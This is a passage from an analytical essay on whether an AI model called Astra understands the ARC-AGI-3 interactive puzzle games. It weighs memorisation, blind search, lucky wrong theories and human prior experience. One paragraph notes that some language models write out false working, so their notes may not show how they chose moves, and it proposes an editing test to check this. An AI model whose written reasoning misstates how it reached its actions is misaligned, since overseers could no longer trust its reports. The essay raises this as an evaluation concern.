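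The private games make direct memorising much harder. They are more difficult than the public games and share few mechanics with them. According to ARC Prize, an entrant in its 2026 competition found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. But nobody outside OpenAI can inspect everything used to train Astra, so outsiders can't rule out that it had practised on similar games.

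After such practice, the score would still be evidence, but of a narrower ability. A model that had played a million invented games would still have to discover the rules and aim of each new one, which a lookup table cannot do. In Wu's terms, it would have shown that it can learn from observations, but only within a family of games it knew well. In Chollet's terms, its generalisation might be only local, because working out small puzzle games on a coloured grid would already be a familiar task.

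### Search by trial

A program can also win without understanding anything if it tries enough actions. ARC Prize's preview competition in the summer of 2025 scored programs mainly by how many levels they completed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. The winner, which scored 12.58%, used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, so it wasted fewer actions. The runner-up recorded every screen it reached and which action led from one to another.

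The runner-up is a mapmaker in Wu's sense because it built a map of an unfamiliar game from its own observations. But the map covered only screens it had already visited, so it was useless on the next level, where the screens were different. Someone who discovers that a tile turns the pattern can use that on every later level. So a system can pass Wu's test for making a map and still fall far short of understanding the game.

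Blind search scores close to zero under the present scoring. A program that takes 5,000 actions on a level with a human baseline of 50 would score 0.01%, and official runs stop at five times the baseline anyway. In the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who received a bonus for finishing a game but not for using fewer actions. Even so, blind trial within the game could not explain such low counts.

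Astra may still have done a great deal of searching in its reasoning, which doesn't use up any actions. In response to an earlier OpenAI model's success on the first ARC benchmark, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that the puzzles can be solved by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. In ARC-AGI-3, however, a system can search usefully in its reasoning only once it has a fairly accurate idea of how the game works, which it has to get by acting. Astra's 99.9% run was still expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

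### Winning with the wrong theory

A player can also finish a level while misunderstanding it. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* summarises an analysis by ARC Prize in which Claude Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 steps while assuming that a click teleports the character. It failed on the next level, where the player had to match shapes precisely and the mistake mattered. Like Sally in the avalanche, the model had first succeeded for a reason unrelated to its assumption. The designers build later levels out of ideas from earlier ones, so finishing a whole game efficiently is much better evidence of understanding than finishing its first level.

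In its notes on the game s5i5, Astra recorded which places on the screen controlled which parts of a mechanism. It also planned sequences of moves, such as extending one part to length 3, retracting another to 2 and then shortening the first to 1. When ARC Prize let it write programs, it wrote a route-finder for the maze game tu93, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. A system that predicts the next screen and corrects itself when it is wrong does much of what Freeborn requires for understanding.

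Some language models added correctly while writing out false working, so a model's written notes may not show how it chose its moves. In the Standard harness, a researcher could test this by editing the notes. If Astra had noted that a control lengthens a part, the researcher could replace "lengthens" with "shortens" in the note and see whether the next moves change accordingly. This would be like editing Othello-GPT's internal board, and it would not require access to the model's weights. ARC Prize does not report such a test.

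The benchmark also doesn't test for goal-directed action in the psychologists' sense, because winning never loses its value. But it does show that a system can identify a result nobody described and choose actions that bring it about, which the CoinRun agent never had to do.

### After the game ends

The Standard harness keeps a model's notes only until the end of a game. Unless someone saves them, a model that has mastered ls20 would have to learn it from scratch the next day. A person would probably remember at least that the patterns have to match.

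Wu's distinctions let us credit the discovery while saying what is missing. A system that draws an accurate map and then loses it has still made a map, just as a person who forgets a game once understood it. But the scores don't support the claim that the system accumulates knowledge by playing. ARC Prize did not test this in people either, since each tester could attempt a game only once. Researchers could test it by letting people and models play a game, then giving them new levels of the same game a week later. They would have to report results with and without access to a model's old notes separately, as they now do for the two harnesses.

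### What human players bring

Defenders of the models can reply that no human player starts without prior knowledge. Many of ARC Prize's testers must have played video games for years. They will try the arrow keys first, expect the second level to build on the first, and guess that a shrinking bar is a bad sign. The designers removed letters and familiar symbols but kept levels, lives and shrinking bars, which are also conventions. Even someone who has never played a video game would bring decades of experience with objects, obstacles and puzzles.

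If earlier practice disqualified a model from understanding, the testers would not understand the games either. But Chollet wanted to compare how efficiently learners acquire skills *given* what they already know and have practised, and the score falls short of this because it counts only actions in the game. When Astra uses half as many actions as a person, it may learn faster, or it may have started better prepared.

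The reply is weaker if a model has trained on close imitations of these games. The testers had broad experience that they acquired for other purposes, whereas such a model would have prepared for this kind of test. To find out how much preparation matters, ARC Prize could compare testers who rarely play video games with those who play every day, and companies could disclose which games their models trained on. More directly, ARC Prize could invent games that break the usual conventions, for example by making a level end only when the bar is empty. People and models that relied on their experience of other games would both need more actions at first, and ARC Prize could measure which recovered sooner.
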